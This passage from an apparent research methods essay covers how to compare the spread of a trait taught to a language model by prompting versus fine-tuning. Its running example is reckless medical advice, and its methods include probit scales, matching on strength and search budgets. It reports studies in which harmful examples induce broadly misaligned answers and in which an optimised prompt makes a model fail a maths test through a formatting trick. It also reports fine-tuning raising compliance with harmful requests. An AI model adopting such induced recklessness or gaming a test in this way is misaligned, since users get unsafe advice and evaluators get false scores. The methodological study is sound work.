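where V is the variance of the runs' true strengths, in probits, and E is the variance of the measurement error.

The bias in the slope depends on how widely the doses vary. With 256 questions and a strength near 60%, the measurement error has a standard deviation of about 0.08 probits. If the fine-tuned runs range from almost no recklessness to almost complete recklessness, their true strengths might have a standard deviation of 1.3 probits, and the estimated slope stays at about 0.57. If the prompted runs follow the same line but most have strengths between 54% and 66%, a standard deviation of only 0.15 probits, their estimated slope will be about 0.44.

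The regression would then estimate d at about −0.13, although both methods follow the same line. Someone who extended the prompting line to 90% strength would expect a spread of 35% instead of 40%, and might conclude that fine-tuning spreads the trait further in strong models. More runs of the same kind would not correct the slope.

Spreading the prompted runs over a wider range of strengths is the best protection, and asking more questions also helps. The researcher can estimate the remaining error by splitting the medical questions at random into two halves and measuring every run on both. Within each method, the correlation between the halves estimates V / (V + E) for a test the length of one half. Dividing the slope from one half by this correlation estimates the true slope.

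## Why ratios and differences give conflicting verdicts

Comparing one run of each method, using a single number to correct for strength, takes much less work than plotting a dozen runs of each. The two obvious choices for that number are the ratio of spread to strength and the percentage points lost between the training task and the other tasks. In the running example, these two measures rank the methods in opposite orders.

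| Invented figures | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Which method spreads the trait further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 60% | 90% | |
| Spread | 20% | 40% | |
| Spread divided by strength | 0.33 | 0.44 | Fine-tuning |
| Points lost between tasks | 40 | 50 | Prompting |
| Distance from the fine-tuning line | none | none | Neither |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the results conflict because each row is based on a different assumption about what the prompted model would do if it were stronger on the training task.

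### The assumption behind each score

A ratio corrects for strength only if spread is proportional to strength. If so, a prompted model with a ratio of 0.33 would have a spread of 30% at a strength of 90%, less than the fine-tuned model's 40%. Subtraction assumes that the loss is the same at every strength. If so, a prompted model that loses 40 points would have a spread of 50% at a strength of 90%, more than the fine-tuned model's 40%. The line fitted to the fine-tuned runs gives 40%.

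The researcher can test the first two assumptions on a single method, by working out both scores at several points along the fine-tuning line.

| Strength | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread on the fine-tuning line | 4% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Spread divided by strength | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Points lost between tasks | 6 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 44 |

Only the learning rate differs between these columns, yet the ratio ranges from 0.33 to 0.55 and the loss from 6 points to 50. Someone who compared the ratios of the 60% and 97% runs might conclude that a high learning rate makes recklessness spread further. The loss in points is biased in favour of weak models. A model with a strength of 10% cannot lose more than 10 points, so it will seem to spread the trait very well even if it gives no reckless advice outside medicine.

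Ratios can also reverse the comparison when the researcher counts safe answers instead of reckless ones. Counting reckless answers gave ratios of 0.33 for the prompted model and 0.44 for the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning seemed to spread the trait more. In the same data, the prompted model gives safe answers to 40% of medical questions and 80% of other questions, so its rate of safe answers doubles. The fine-tuned model's rate rises from 10% to 60%, a factor of six. Because this increase is larger, fine-tuning now seems to spread the trait less.

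Converting the rates to probits before subtracting does not solve the problem. The prompted model loses 1.09 probits between tasks and the fine-tuned model loses 1.53, although both are on the same line. Subtracting probits assumes that the line has a slope of 1, but the slope here is 0.57. The correct score subtracts 0.57 times the probit of strength from the probit of spread, which gives about −0.98 for both models. But estimating the slope requires runs at several strengths, so this score takes most of the work that using a single number was meant to avoid.

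Either score works when strength and spread are roughly equal, as they were when Mukherjee and colleagues taught models sycophancy. Their ratio would be near 1 and their difference near zero at any dose. For unsafe advice, most of the slopes were well below 1, and neither score would have stayed constant across doses.

### Traits the model already shows

Ratios also mislead when the untouched model already shows the trait. Suppose the trait is sycophancy and the untouched model flatters users in 20% of its answers on every subject. A weak prompt raises this to 30% on the training task and 22% elsewhere, while fine-tuning raises it to 80% and 44%.

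| Invented figures | Untouched | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Spread | 20% | 22% | 44% |
| Spread divided by strength | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Gain in spread divided by gain in strength | undefined | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The plain ratio of sycophancy outside the training task to sycophancy on it is higher for the prompted model than for the fine-tuned one, and highest for the untouched model. Most of the prompted model's sycophancy outside the training task was already there without the prompt. Subtracting the untouched model's rates before taking the ratio puts fine-tuning ahead of prompting, because the prompt added 10 points on the training task but only 2 elsewhere. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio of gains to score how well the effects of steering carry over to other languages.

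A ratio of gains is better, but using it still assumes that the gains are proportional, and it becomes very noisy when the gain in strength is small. With 256 questions in each test and independent errors, the prompted model's ratio of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.37, so the true value could easily be zero or 0.5. The fine-tuned model's ratio of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.07. Hunter and colleagues limit this noise by excluding runs that barely changed the taught trait from their spillover analysis, but their results therefore describe only runs in which the method worked.

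### Differences that a change of scale can remove

The conflict between ratios and differences is an example of a general problem in statistics. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the running example, when the task changes from medicine to other subjects, the fine-tuned model drops 50 points and the prompted model drops 40, so task and method interact. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists that many interactions of this kind depend on the scale of measurement.

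*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h is the same change in speed as going from 60 to 70 km/h, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. The benefit of going 10 km/h faster therefore depends on the starting speed if one measures time, but not if one measures speed.

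Loftus's example was a memory experiment in which the chance of a correct answer falls faster in one condition than in another. He assumed that this chance rises with some underlying quality of the stored information, and drew four possible curves relating the two. Quality also fell faster in that condition under two of the curves, but it fell equally fast in both conditions under the third and more slowly under the fourth. Psychologists usually care about memory rather than the percentage of correct answers, so they could not say which condition produced faster forgetting without knowing the curve.

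The same analysis applies to reckless advice, where the prompted model falls from 60% to 20% and the fine-tuned model from 90% to 40%. Both falls include the range from 60% to 40%, so which model falls further depends only on whether the scale counts the drop from 90% to 60% as larger or smaller than the drop from 40% to 20%.

| Scale | Prompted model's loss | Fine-tuned model's loss | Smaller loss |
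|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 | 50 | Prompted |
| Square root of the rate | 0.327 | 0.316 | Fine-tuned, barely |
| Logarithm of the rate | 1.10 | 0.81 | Fine-tuned |
| Probit | 1.09 | 1.53 | Prompted |
| Log-odds | 1.79 | 2.60 | Prompted |

Comparing ratios is equivalent to comparing losses on a logarithmic scale, which stretches the differences between low rates. The two losses would be exactly equal on a scale slightly closer to percentages than the square-root scale is. An interaction is called removable if some order-preserving change of scale eliminates it.

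Changing the scale cannot remove a crossover interaction. In an earlier example, the prompted model had rates of 60% on medical questions and 35% elsewhere, while the fine-tuned model had rates of 90% and 30%. The fine-tuned model is more reckless about medicine and less reckless about everything else. Both facts hold on any scale that keeps higher rates above lower ones, so the fine-tuned model has the larger loss from medical to other questions on every such scale. It would still have the larger loss if the two kinds of questions needed different scales, because this result only depends on comparing the models on the same questions.

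When two models have equal strength on the training task, the ratio and the difference must agree on which model's trait spreads less. If both models have a strength of 90% and their spreads are 40% and 25%, the second model loses more on any scale. This is the main reason to match runs on strength instead of correcting for it afterwards. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such patterns "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on the two starting values being truly equal, which a non-significant difference does not establish. They add that a test can make two groups look equal just by being too easy or too hard, which may be happening when two models both score 100%.

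Crossovers seem to be rare in practice. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, of which only four were clearly or apparently nonremovable. They also showed examples to 100 people, mostly psychology students and staff, and only four recognised a removable interaction as removable.

Even with a full strength–spread plot, some conclusions depend on the scale. Suppose that prompted models lie 0.3 probits above the fine-tuning line at every strength. At strengths of 30%, 60% and 90%, their spread exceeds the fine-tuned models' by about 6, 9 and 12 percentage points, so the gap seems to grow as the trait gets stronger. The ratio of their spreads falls from about 1.6 to 1.3, so on that scale the gap shrinks. In probits, it stays the same. Prompting spreads the trait further on every scale, because the prompted model has the higher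 rate at each strength.

Loftus pointed out that it isn't enough to know that rates follow some S-shaped curve, as the probit does, because such a curve stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, and the result depends on exactly where. A researcher needs a reason to prefer a particular curve. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) gives one for memory. It assumes that the strengths of a person's memories follow a bell curve and that the person recalls only those above a threshold. If all the memories then fade at a steady rate, the percentage recalled falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Converting the percentages to probits would turn that curve back into a straight line. The earlier argument for using probits with traits has the same form, with questions in place of memories, and is about as speculative.

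### The dispute over forgetting rates

Memory researchers have argued for decades about whether people who learn something better also forget it more slowly, and their problem has the same structure. Well-taught people start with higher scores, just as the fine-tuned model starts with a higher rate of reckless medical advice, so researchers have to decide how to compare how much each group remembers later.

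In 1983, Slamecka and McElree taught people verbal material to one of two levels and tested them after delays of up to five days. The better-taught group recalled more at every delay, but both groups lost about the same number of items. Slamecka and McElree concluded that the rate of forgetting does not depend on how well people learned the material. Counting the items lost over time is equivalent to counting the points lost between tasks.

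Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, objected to Slamecka and McElree's method with an analogy. Suppose two lumps of radioactive material, weighing 20 and 10 units, decay at the same rate. The large lump loses more weight each day, so a physicist using their method would conclude that a lump's decay depends on its size. But once the large lump has shrunk to 10 units, it behaves exactly as the small one did at the start.

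Loftus proposed comparing how long each group takes to fall from the same starting score to the same lower score. In an experiment from 1929, people practised lists for either 150% or 200% of the trials they needed to master them. Recall took 3.0 days to fall from 4.65 items to 2.05 in the first group, and 4.1 days in the second. By this measure, better learning slows forgetting, and Loftus found the same pattern in four other studies, including one of Slamecka and McElree's own experiments. The result does not depend on the scale, because equal scores stay equal under any transformation. The method does require the groups' scores to overlap, and enough delays to show the shape of each curve. A strength–spread plot has the same requirements, with doses in place of delays.

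Slamecka replied that Loftus was comparing memories of different ages. Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues (2022) explain the objection in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*. If one group starts at ten items and the other at eight, Loftus has to wait until the first group has fallen to eight before comparing them, and by then its memories are older. Older memories tend to fade more slowly than equally strong new ones, so age alone could produce Loftus's result. Rivera-Lares and colleagues therefore kept the original measure. In four experiments, they showed people 36 sentences two, four or six times and tested them at delays between 30 seconds and a week. More repetitions generally raised recall but did not change the rate of loss.

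Loftus got his answer partly from Slamecka and McElree's own results, so the dispute was not about the data. He accepted that the choice between the definitions was largely a matter of taste. His objection about scale is still hard to answer, because equal losses in items recalled become unequal on almost any nonlinear scale. Slamecka's objection is just as serious, because reaching equal performance can introduce a new difference between the groups.

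Studies of amnesia faced the same difficulty. In the 1970s, Huppert and Piercy wanted to know whether people with amnesia forget pictures unusually fast or just learn them badly. They adjusted viewing time much like a dose, showing each picture to seven patients for four or eight seconds and to six healthy people for one second (Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert, 2014, *Measuring forgetting*). Both groups then recognised the pictures about equally well after ten minutes, and their scores fell at similar rates over the next week. The patients seemed to have trouble learning the pictures rather than remembering them once learned.

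Critics noticed that the longer exposures made the presentation longer. The ten minutes began when the presentation ended, so by the first test more time had passed since the patients saw the average picture. They might already have done much of their forgetting by then, which would make their later forgetting look normal. The remedy was to follow each short exposure with a blank screen, so that every picture took the same time for everyone.

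H.M., a patient with severe amnesia, needed an even larger adjustment. Freed, Corkin and Cohen (1987), in *Forgetting in H.M*, showed him each slide for 20 seconds, compared with one second for healthy people, and found that he then forgot at a largely normal rate. Huppert and Piercy had earlier reported that he forgot rapidly. *Did H.M. exhibit accelerated long-term forgetting?* (2024) reanalysed both studies with linear and nonlinear models and found a normal rate whether or not his initial performance closely matched the healthy group's. It concludes that a perfect match is not always necessary, particularly when achieving one may change how people learn or retrieve the material.

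This history supports comparing prompted and fine-tuned models at equal strength, but also recording how they were made equal. Adding forty more examples to a prompt may raise the prompted model's strength to the fine-tuned model's level, but it may also affect later answers in some other way, as the longer exposures may have done. The blank screen suggests a general remedy, which is to give the other group everything that came with the adjustment except the part that teaches.

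Loftus also noted that his method assumes that two people with equal scores are in the same state. He doubted that this would be true if one had learned by forming mental images and the other by repetition. Prompting and fine-tuning may differ at least as much, unless both act on a single belief state, as Berczi and colleagues suggest.

### Choosing a score

A ratio is safe to use when the two models have nearly the same strength, because every reasonable score puts them in the same order. It is also safe when the untouched model almost never shows the trait and several doses of each method give a constant ratio across the range being compared. In the running example, the ratio is nearly constant between strengths of 30% and 60%, so it can be used to compare two models in that range, but not a model at 60% with one at 90%.

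In other cases, the researcher should report the full plot, along with the strength and spread of every run and of the untouched model, so that readers can calculate any score they prefer. For rates, the probit is a sensible default because it worked well for Mukherjee and colleagues. The researcher should choose the scale before looking at the results on spread, estimate the slope instead of assuming that it is 1, and repeat the analysis with log-odds and plain percentages. If changing the scale changes which method spreads the trait further, the runs are too far apart in strength to answer the question, and the researcher needs new runs at strengths that both methods can reach.

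## Giving prompting and fine-tuning comparable data and effort

The strength a method can reach depends partly on how hard the researcher tries. Someone who tries only one hand-written prompt may conclude that prompting cannot make a model reckless 90% of the time, even though the twentieth prompt would have done so.

### How effort becomes lopsided

A researcher who mostly trains models might fine-tune on 3,000 reckless medical answers, trying a dozen learning rates, then paste eight of the answers into a prompt for comparison. Someone who mostly writes prompts might search automatically through hundreds of prompts but fine-tune only once, with default settings.

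Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, list flaws in earlier comparisons of the two methods. Some that favoured fine-tuning used different model sizes or unequal numbers of examples, and some that favoured prompting trained too little. One of these made a single pass through the data. Awadalla and colleagues, whose prompted question-answering models lay above the fine-tuning trend, made two to five. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the best stopping point was typically 7.5 passes for Llama-2 models and 37 for Llama-3 models.

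Uneven effort mostly changes strength, which matching can correct for, but it can also change spread at equal strength. Mosbach and colleagues prompted a 30-billion-parameter model with ten different sets of 16 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On new questions from the training task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, and the best set reached 74.9%. On a harder test of the same skill, where guessing gives 50%, the average was 56.7% and the best was 72.3%. Sets that scored similarly on the training task scored very differently on the harder test, so someone who tried only one set could have reported almost any accuracy in that range.

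Fine-tuning has the same problem. The choice of layers can affect spread at equal strength, as it did in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments. A researcher who searches over layers may therefore choose a recipe with unusually low or high spread, even when selecting only for strength.

### Comparisons that equalised the data

Before Mosbach and colleagues' work, several studies had found that fine-tuned models did worse than prompted ones on unfamiliar data. One compared a fine-tuned model of 350 million parameters with a prompted model 500 times as large. Mosbach and colleagues used the same seven models for both methods, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave each method 16 examples, drawn at random ten times. The training tasks were two collections of sentence pairs, RTE and MNLI. The harder test, HANS, consists of pairs that share most of their words, so a model that relies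 on shared words gets many of them wrong.

The result depended heavily on which model sizes were compared. After RTE examples, the prompted 30-billion model beat the fine-tuned 350-million model by 9 points on HANS. It beat a fine-tuned model of its own size by only 2 points, and at smaller sizes fine-tuning did better.

| Fine-tuned score minus prompted score, same model | RTE | HANS after RTE | MNLI | HANS after MNLI |
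|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion parameters | +1 | +12 | −1 | +9 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0 | +11 | −3 | +8 |
| 30 billion parameters | +1 | −2 | −6 | 0 |

Mosbach and colleagues did not try to equalise performance on the training task, but at 13 billion parameters prompting and fine-tuning had the same average score on RTE. Fine-tuning was 11 points better on HANS. This is close to a comparison at equal strength, and it favours fine-tuning, unlike Awadalla and colleagues' results. It is weak evidence about traits, though, because HANS tests whether a model avoids a shortcut, not whether it carries a new habit into other subjects. The RTE scores were also not far above chance, with so few examples.

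Ghosh and colleagues went further in equalising effort. They taught 18 models artificial languages, each a set of strings produced by grammar rules, so the languages could not have been in any model's pretraining data. Prompting and fine-tuning used the same strings. For fine-tuning, they chose the number of passes over the strings that worked best, up to 50, and for prompting, the number of repetitions of the examples that worked best, up to 16. They tested whether each model gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error.

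In most models, fine-tuning did better than prompting on the language being taught, and the two methods did about equally well on languages with altered rules. This is weak evidence that prompting generalises further at equal strength. The weaker prompted models generalised as far as the stronger fine-tuned ones, but both methods did well only on the most similar language, which left little room for a difference to appear. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI, fine-tuning generalised better, as Mosbach and colleagues had found.

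Lampinen and Chaudhry studied facts instead of skills. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or placed the documents in its context, then asked questions whose answers the documents implied but did not state. In one dataset, each training sentence gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, such as the director of an invented film. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in context and almost always wrong after fine-tuning, although guessing among the four options would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names that had appeared as answers during training, whatever the question.

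Prompting also did better on most of the other tests, with several exceptions:

- When the documents gave only one fact about a category, prompting was barely better than fine-tuning at inferring the rest.
- A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some questions, including simple syllogisms.
- On an invented procedure resembling calculus, prompting was ahead with few examples, but only fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew.

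The data were not always equal either. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents, because the model did worse with longer contexts. Lampinen and Chaudhry also did not equalise performance on the training material. In their richest dataset, prompting was somewhat better even on questions that reworded the training facts, so part of its lead on harder questions may reflect better learning of those facts.

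Fine-tuning often beat prompting when Lampinen and Chaudhry put more effort into the training data. They had a model read the training documents, write out what followed from them, and add these inferences to the training set. Both methods started from the same documents, so the earlier gap partly reflected how much work had gone into preparing the fine-tuning data.

A prompted model can look up a fact, such as a celebrity's name, in its context, while a fine-tuned model has to recall it. Prompting may have no such advantage with traits, because a model doesn't need to look anything up to give reckless advice about ladders.

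### Instructions and demonstrations

Equal numbers of examples don't make a comparison fair if the prompt also contains an instruction. A system prompt that says "give reckless advice" applies to every subject. A model that obeys it might be reckless on 90% of medical questions and 85% of others, while a model fine-tuned on reckless medical answers might reach 90% and 40%. The two models are equally reckless on medical questions, but only the prompted one received an instruction that covered other subjects, so the comparison mainly shows that the prompted model follows instructions.

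Examples from a single subject leave it unclear how broadly a trait applies. Eight reckless medical answers could come from an assistant that is careless about medicine, one that is careless about everything, or one that wants to hurt people. Narrow fine-tuning data has the same ambiguity, so its closest counterpart is a prompt that contains examples but no instruction.

| Prompt | Scope | Closest fine-tuning counterpart |
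|---|---|---|
| "Give reckless advice" | Every subject | Reckless answers on many subjects |
| "Give reckless advice about medicine, and careful advice otherwise" | Medicine only | Reckless medical answers mixed with careful answers on other subjects |
| Reckless medical answers, no instruction | Left open | Reckless medical answers only |

Even a vague instruction can matter more than the examples. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini eight harmful answers in different layouts and also tried adding a request to keep following the pattern, style and attitude of the earlier text. With harmful financial advice laid out as documents, the request raised the rate of misaligned answers on a broad set of questions from 0% to 68.0%. With a log of an assistant's past answers instead, the rate rose from 3.9% to 52.3%. In a related test, the same kind of request had no effect when the documents contained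 safe advice. A description of the harmful persona could also replace the examples.

These rates come from broad questions, and the request may have made the model more reckless about finance too. Even so, a prompt that includes "continue in this style" is partly an instruction about how widely to apply the style. A researcher who wants a counterpart to narrow fine-tuning should leave such phrases out, or add the same phrase to the fine-tuned model's training and test prompts.

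Adding examples does not always strengthen a prompt. In Liu and colleagues' finance experiments, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts because Gemini refused more often. Putting hundreds of examples in a prompt to match a training set might therefore weaken the effect.

### Searching for a prompt

Automatic search can find much better prompts than most people write by hand. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a simple prompt and repeatedly revises it. In each round, the model attempts a few tasks. A language model then reads the attempts, scores and any error messages, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger set. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one task,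 which keeps the search from getting stuck on a single early success.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a common form of reinforcement learning on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B. The average score was 45.2% with the starting prompts, 48.9% after reinforcement learning and 54.9% with GEPA's prompts. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. Reinforcement learning scored higher on one set of competition mathematics problems, 38% to 32%. These are accuracy scores and don't directly measure traits, but a comparison that uses one hand-written prompt may badly understate what prompting can do.

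A search can also raise the score without producing the intended behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics. The resulting prompt, which contained trivia about honey, rivers and dolphins, cut the model's accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its responses with the literal placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer, and had not become worse at mathematics in the ordinary sense. A search for reckless medical advice could likewise find a prompt that makes the model leave out one caution the judge looks for but still give sensible advice. The researcher should read some of the answers and score them with a second judge that the search did not use.

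The size of the search also matters. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that studied harmful answers) limited six search methods to 250 calls to the model. GEPA returned the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant.", in 86% of its 105 runs. Its first round of testing can take several hundred calls, so it often reached the limit before it could choose a better prompt. On one model, raising the limit to 1,000 calls reduced these failures from 71% of runs to 5%. A paper that reports using GEPA may therefore have tested an unoptimised prompt.

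A searched prompt may also be more specialised than a hand-written one. In the same experiments, prompts from the team's own method, BudgetAPO, raised scores by 7.1 points on the task they were written for and lowered them by 0.3 points on others. The exception was a pair of instruction-following tasks, where prompts written for either one helped with both. If a search for medical recklessness fills the prompt with medical details, the trait may spread less than it would from a plainer prompt of equal strength. Nobody has tested this for traits, but the possibility is a good reason to include both searched and unsearched prompts.

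The best way to check whether a prompt received too little effort is to put more effort into it and see what changes. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) does this when comparing a new method, which alternates between prompt search and reinforcement learning, with a baseline that searches for a prompt once and then trains. The baseline scored 18.7% on a difficult task, against 22.9% for the new method. A second version of the baseline, with as large a search budget as the new method, scored 18.5%, so too little prompt search did not explain the gap.

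### A protocol

A researcher can apply the same principle from the start, by deciding how much effort each method gets and recording what it achieved.

1. Draw the examples for both methods from the same pool, and report how many each method used. Any examples that a model writes must stay within the training task, since reckless answers about cooking would teach the spread directly.
2. State a budget for each method in advance, including the number of prompts or training settings, the number of test answers and the hours of human work.
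3. Tune on strength only, using questions from the training task that serve no other purpose. For a comparison at equal strength, aim for a target such as 70%, not the highest possible rate.
4. Keep several prompts and several training runs that reach the target, with different examples and random seeds. Choose them by a fixed rule, such as closeness to the target.
5. Measure their strength again on fresh questions, and only then measure spread.
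6. Report the results at several budgets, including the runs that failed.

Tuning on spread would bias the comparison. Suppose 20 prompts all have a strength of 70%, and their spread averages 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest spread among them would be about 39% on average. If the researcher compared that prompt with a single fine-tuned model whose spread was also typically 30%, prompting would appear to spread the trait 9 points further, even though the methods do not differ.

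Mosbach and colleagues' results contain a real example. The figures in the table above come from fine-tuned models saved when they did best on the training task. When the researchers instead kept the versions that did best on HANS, the 30-billion fine-tuned model went from 2 points behind prompting to 6 points ahead after training on RTE, and from level to 10 points ahead after training on MNLI, though its scores on the training tasks fell. Prompting has no saved versions to choose from, so only fine-tuning benefited. Just 50 HANS questions were enough to identify the versions that generalised well, so even a brief look at spread can give fine-tuning this advantage.

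The comparison needs several prompts and seeds because a single pair of runs can be unrepresentative. When Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison of layouts with ten different sets of harmful answers, the gap between the layouts ranged from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 points for extreme sports.

The researcher also has to divide the budget between trying more prompts and testing each one more carefully. With 1,000 answers, testing 20 prompts on 50 questions each gives a standard error of about 6.5 points at a strength of 70%. Testing four prompts on 250 questions each reduces it to 2.9 points, but the four may not include a good prompt. BudgetAPO starts with 16 trial answers to estimate how much scores vary, then uses more questions per prompt on noisier tasks. With 250 calls and two new prompts per round, it can run 11 rounds with 10 questions per prompt or four rounds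 with 25.

### Showing results at every budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, argued that a single best score hides how much tuning went into it. They proposed plotting the score a researcher should expect after trying n random settings, for every n up to the number tried. If v stands for each score observed and P for the share of runs, the estimate is

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(score ≤ v)ⁿ − P(score < v)ⁿ].

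The bracketed term is the probability that v is the highest of n scores drawn at random from those observed, so the plot needs no new runs.

One example from Dodge and colleagues resembles the choice between prompting and fine-tuning. An earlier study had found it better to leave a pretrained component of a language classifier unchanged than to train it further. Dodge and colleagues found the same for computing budgets between about six hours and one day. With ten days, further training was better, and with less than two hours, a simpler component beat both.

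Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that this estimate is biased downward, because the formula can draw the same run twice and waste a try. Suppose three prompts have strengths of 40%, 60% and 80%. The formula gives 68.9% for the expected best of two, but the three possible pairs of different prompts have best scores of 60%, 80% and 80%, which average 73.3%. Averaging over sets of different runs in this way removes the bias.

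To compare at equal strength, the researcher can adapt the method by repeatedly drawing n different runs at random, keeping the one closest to the target strength and recording its spread. The average spread is what a researcher with a budget of n runs would typically have found. This works only if the runs are independent. In a search like GEPA's, each prompt builds on earlier ones, so the researcher has to repeat the whole search at each budget.

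### The lack of a common unit

One objection is that nobody can say how many prompts equal one training run. Ghosh and colleagues equalised data but not computation, because fine-tuning needs extra computation during training, while prompting needs it each time the model answers. Suppose there are 50 examples, each 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Prompting then processes 10,000 extra tokens per question. Training on the examples for ten passes processes 100,000 tokens, each requiring perhaps three times as much computation. Prompting therefore uses less total computation until about 30 questions and more after that, unless the computer stores its work on the examples between questions.

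Other units have similar problems. Agrawal and colleagues count attempts by the model being prompted, but not the work of the model that rewrites the prompts. Hours of human work depend on skill, and prices change.

The objection is correct, but the researcher can often avoid choosing a unit by varying the two budgets separately. The invented figures below show how many percentage points further the trait spreads with prompting than with fine-tuning when both have a strength of 70%.

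| | 5 training settings | 25 training settings | 125 training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | −6 | −7 | −7 |
| 100 prompts | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| 1,000 prompts | +9 | +8 | +8 |

If every number in such a table had the same sign and the margins of error were small, the result would hold however many prompts the researcher counted as equal to one training run. Here the researcher still doesn't need to choose that number, because the sign changes only with the number of prompts, and trying more training settings makes almost no difference. Fine-tuning spreads this trait further than a prompt chosen from ten, but less far than one chosen from a hundred or more.

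## Differences that remain when strength is equal

A prompted model and a fine-tuned model that both give reckless answers to 70% of medical questions can still differ in ways that affect their answers to questions about ladders or savings. The researcher may have picked runs that are unusual for their method. Training may have changed the fine-tuned model in ways unrelated to recklessness. The prompted model still has a page of reckless answers in its prompt, and it may be playing a role that the prompt suggests the user wants.

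### Setting a dose or selecting a run

Strength is itself a result of the method, and comparing groups that have the same result can create a false difference. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain this in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* with a school that randomly assigns some students to a civics class and later checks who votes. Suppose a researcher looks only at students who have little interest in politics after the class. Those who took the class are the ones it failed to interest, and many come from the poorest families, who vote least anyway. Those who did not take it include many whom the class would have interested. The class may then seem to reduce voting even if it had no effect on voting.

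Montgomery and colleagues also produced the error in a real experiment. They showed 1,234 people a short biography of a Colorado judge. For a randomly chosen group, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who then rated her politics as close to their own, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The extra fact had made her look more conservative, so the people who rated her politics as close to their own were more conservative in that group than in the other.

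The same thing can happen with models. In an invented example, some sets of reckless medical answers are blatant and others are mild. Spread is always half of strength, plus 5 points for blatant sets or minus 5 for mild ones. The method affects spread only through strength. The results at the doses the researcher happened to use are as follows.

| Examples (invented figures) | Prompted: strength | Prompted: spread | Fine-tuned: strength | Fine-tuned: spread |
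|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Blatant | 70% | 40% | 90% | 50% |

The only matched pair is at 70% strength, where the spread is 40% for the prompted model and 30% for the fine-tuned model. This 10-point difference comes from the examples rather than from prompting itself, because the prompted model needed blatant examples to reach 70%, while the fine-tuned model reached it with mild ones. Measuring both models again on fresh questions would not reveal this, because both strengths really are 70%. Plotting spread against strength for the four runs would not reveal it either, because the prompting line would lie 10 points above the fine-tuning line.

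The researcher can avoid the error by matching strength through the dose, meaning the length of the training or the prompt. If the researcher gives both methods the blatant examples and shortens the training until the fine-tuned model's strength is 70%, both models have a spread of 40%. If the researcher gives both the mild examples and lengthens the prompt instead, both models have a spread of 30%.

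The researcher can try both methods on several sets of examples. For each set, a few trial runs show which dose of each method gives about 70%. The researcher fixes those doses, makes new runs with new random seeds, and keeps every new run, including any that come out at 64% or 77%. The average strengths should be close, and a regression can correct for a small remaining gap. If one method can't reach 70% on a set, that set belongs in a separate report, because dropping it without saying so would be another way of selecting on the result.

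Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs from a large existing collection. They varied the learning rate so widely that it probably caused most of the differences in strength, leaving little room for chance differences between runs to affect the pairing. Chance differences are a greater risk with prompts, where the choice of examples can matter as much as their number.

Excluding failed runs also selects runs by strength. Hunter and colleagues excluded the 24 of 240 runs that had barely changed the taught trait. On Qwen3.5-9B, this removed six of the 24 traits for in-context examples and five for supervised fine-tuning, with only four traits removed for both. An average over the remaining runs would therefore compare the two methods on different sets of traits. A direct comparison should use only the 17 traits that passed under both methods.

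### Training that teaches nothing in particular

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when the examples aren't meant to teach any trait. To measure this, Hunter and colleagues built neutral datasets the same way as their others, but without a target trait. They trained three copies of each of three models on these datasets and scored each copy on all 24 traits. They also calculated what they call drift, the average change in a trait across the runs that taught something else.

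Three of the traits moved as follows in Qwen3.5-9B. One unit is roughly one standard deviation of the judge's scores, after conversion to log-odds.

| Trait | Change after neutral training | Average change after training on other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.15 | +0.72 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.15 | +0.56 |
| Caring about the user | −0.34 | −0.99 |

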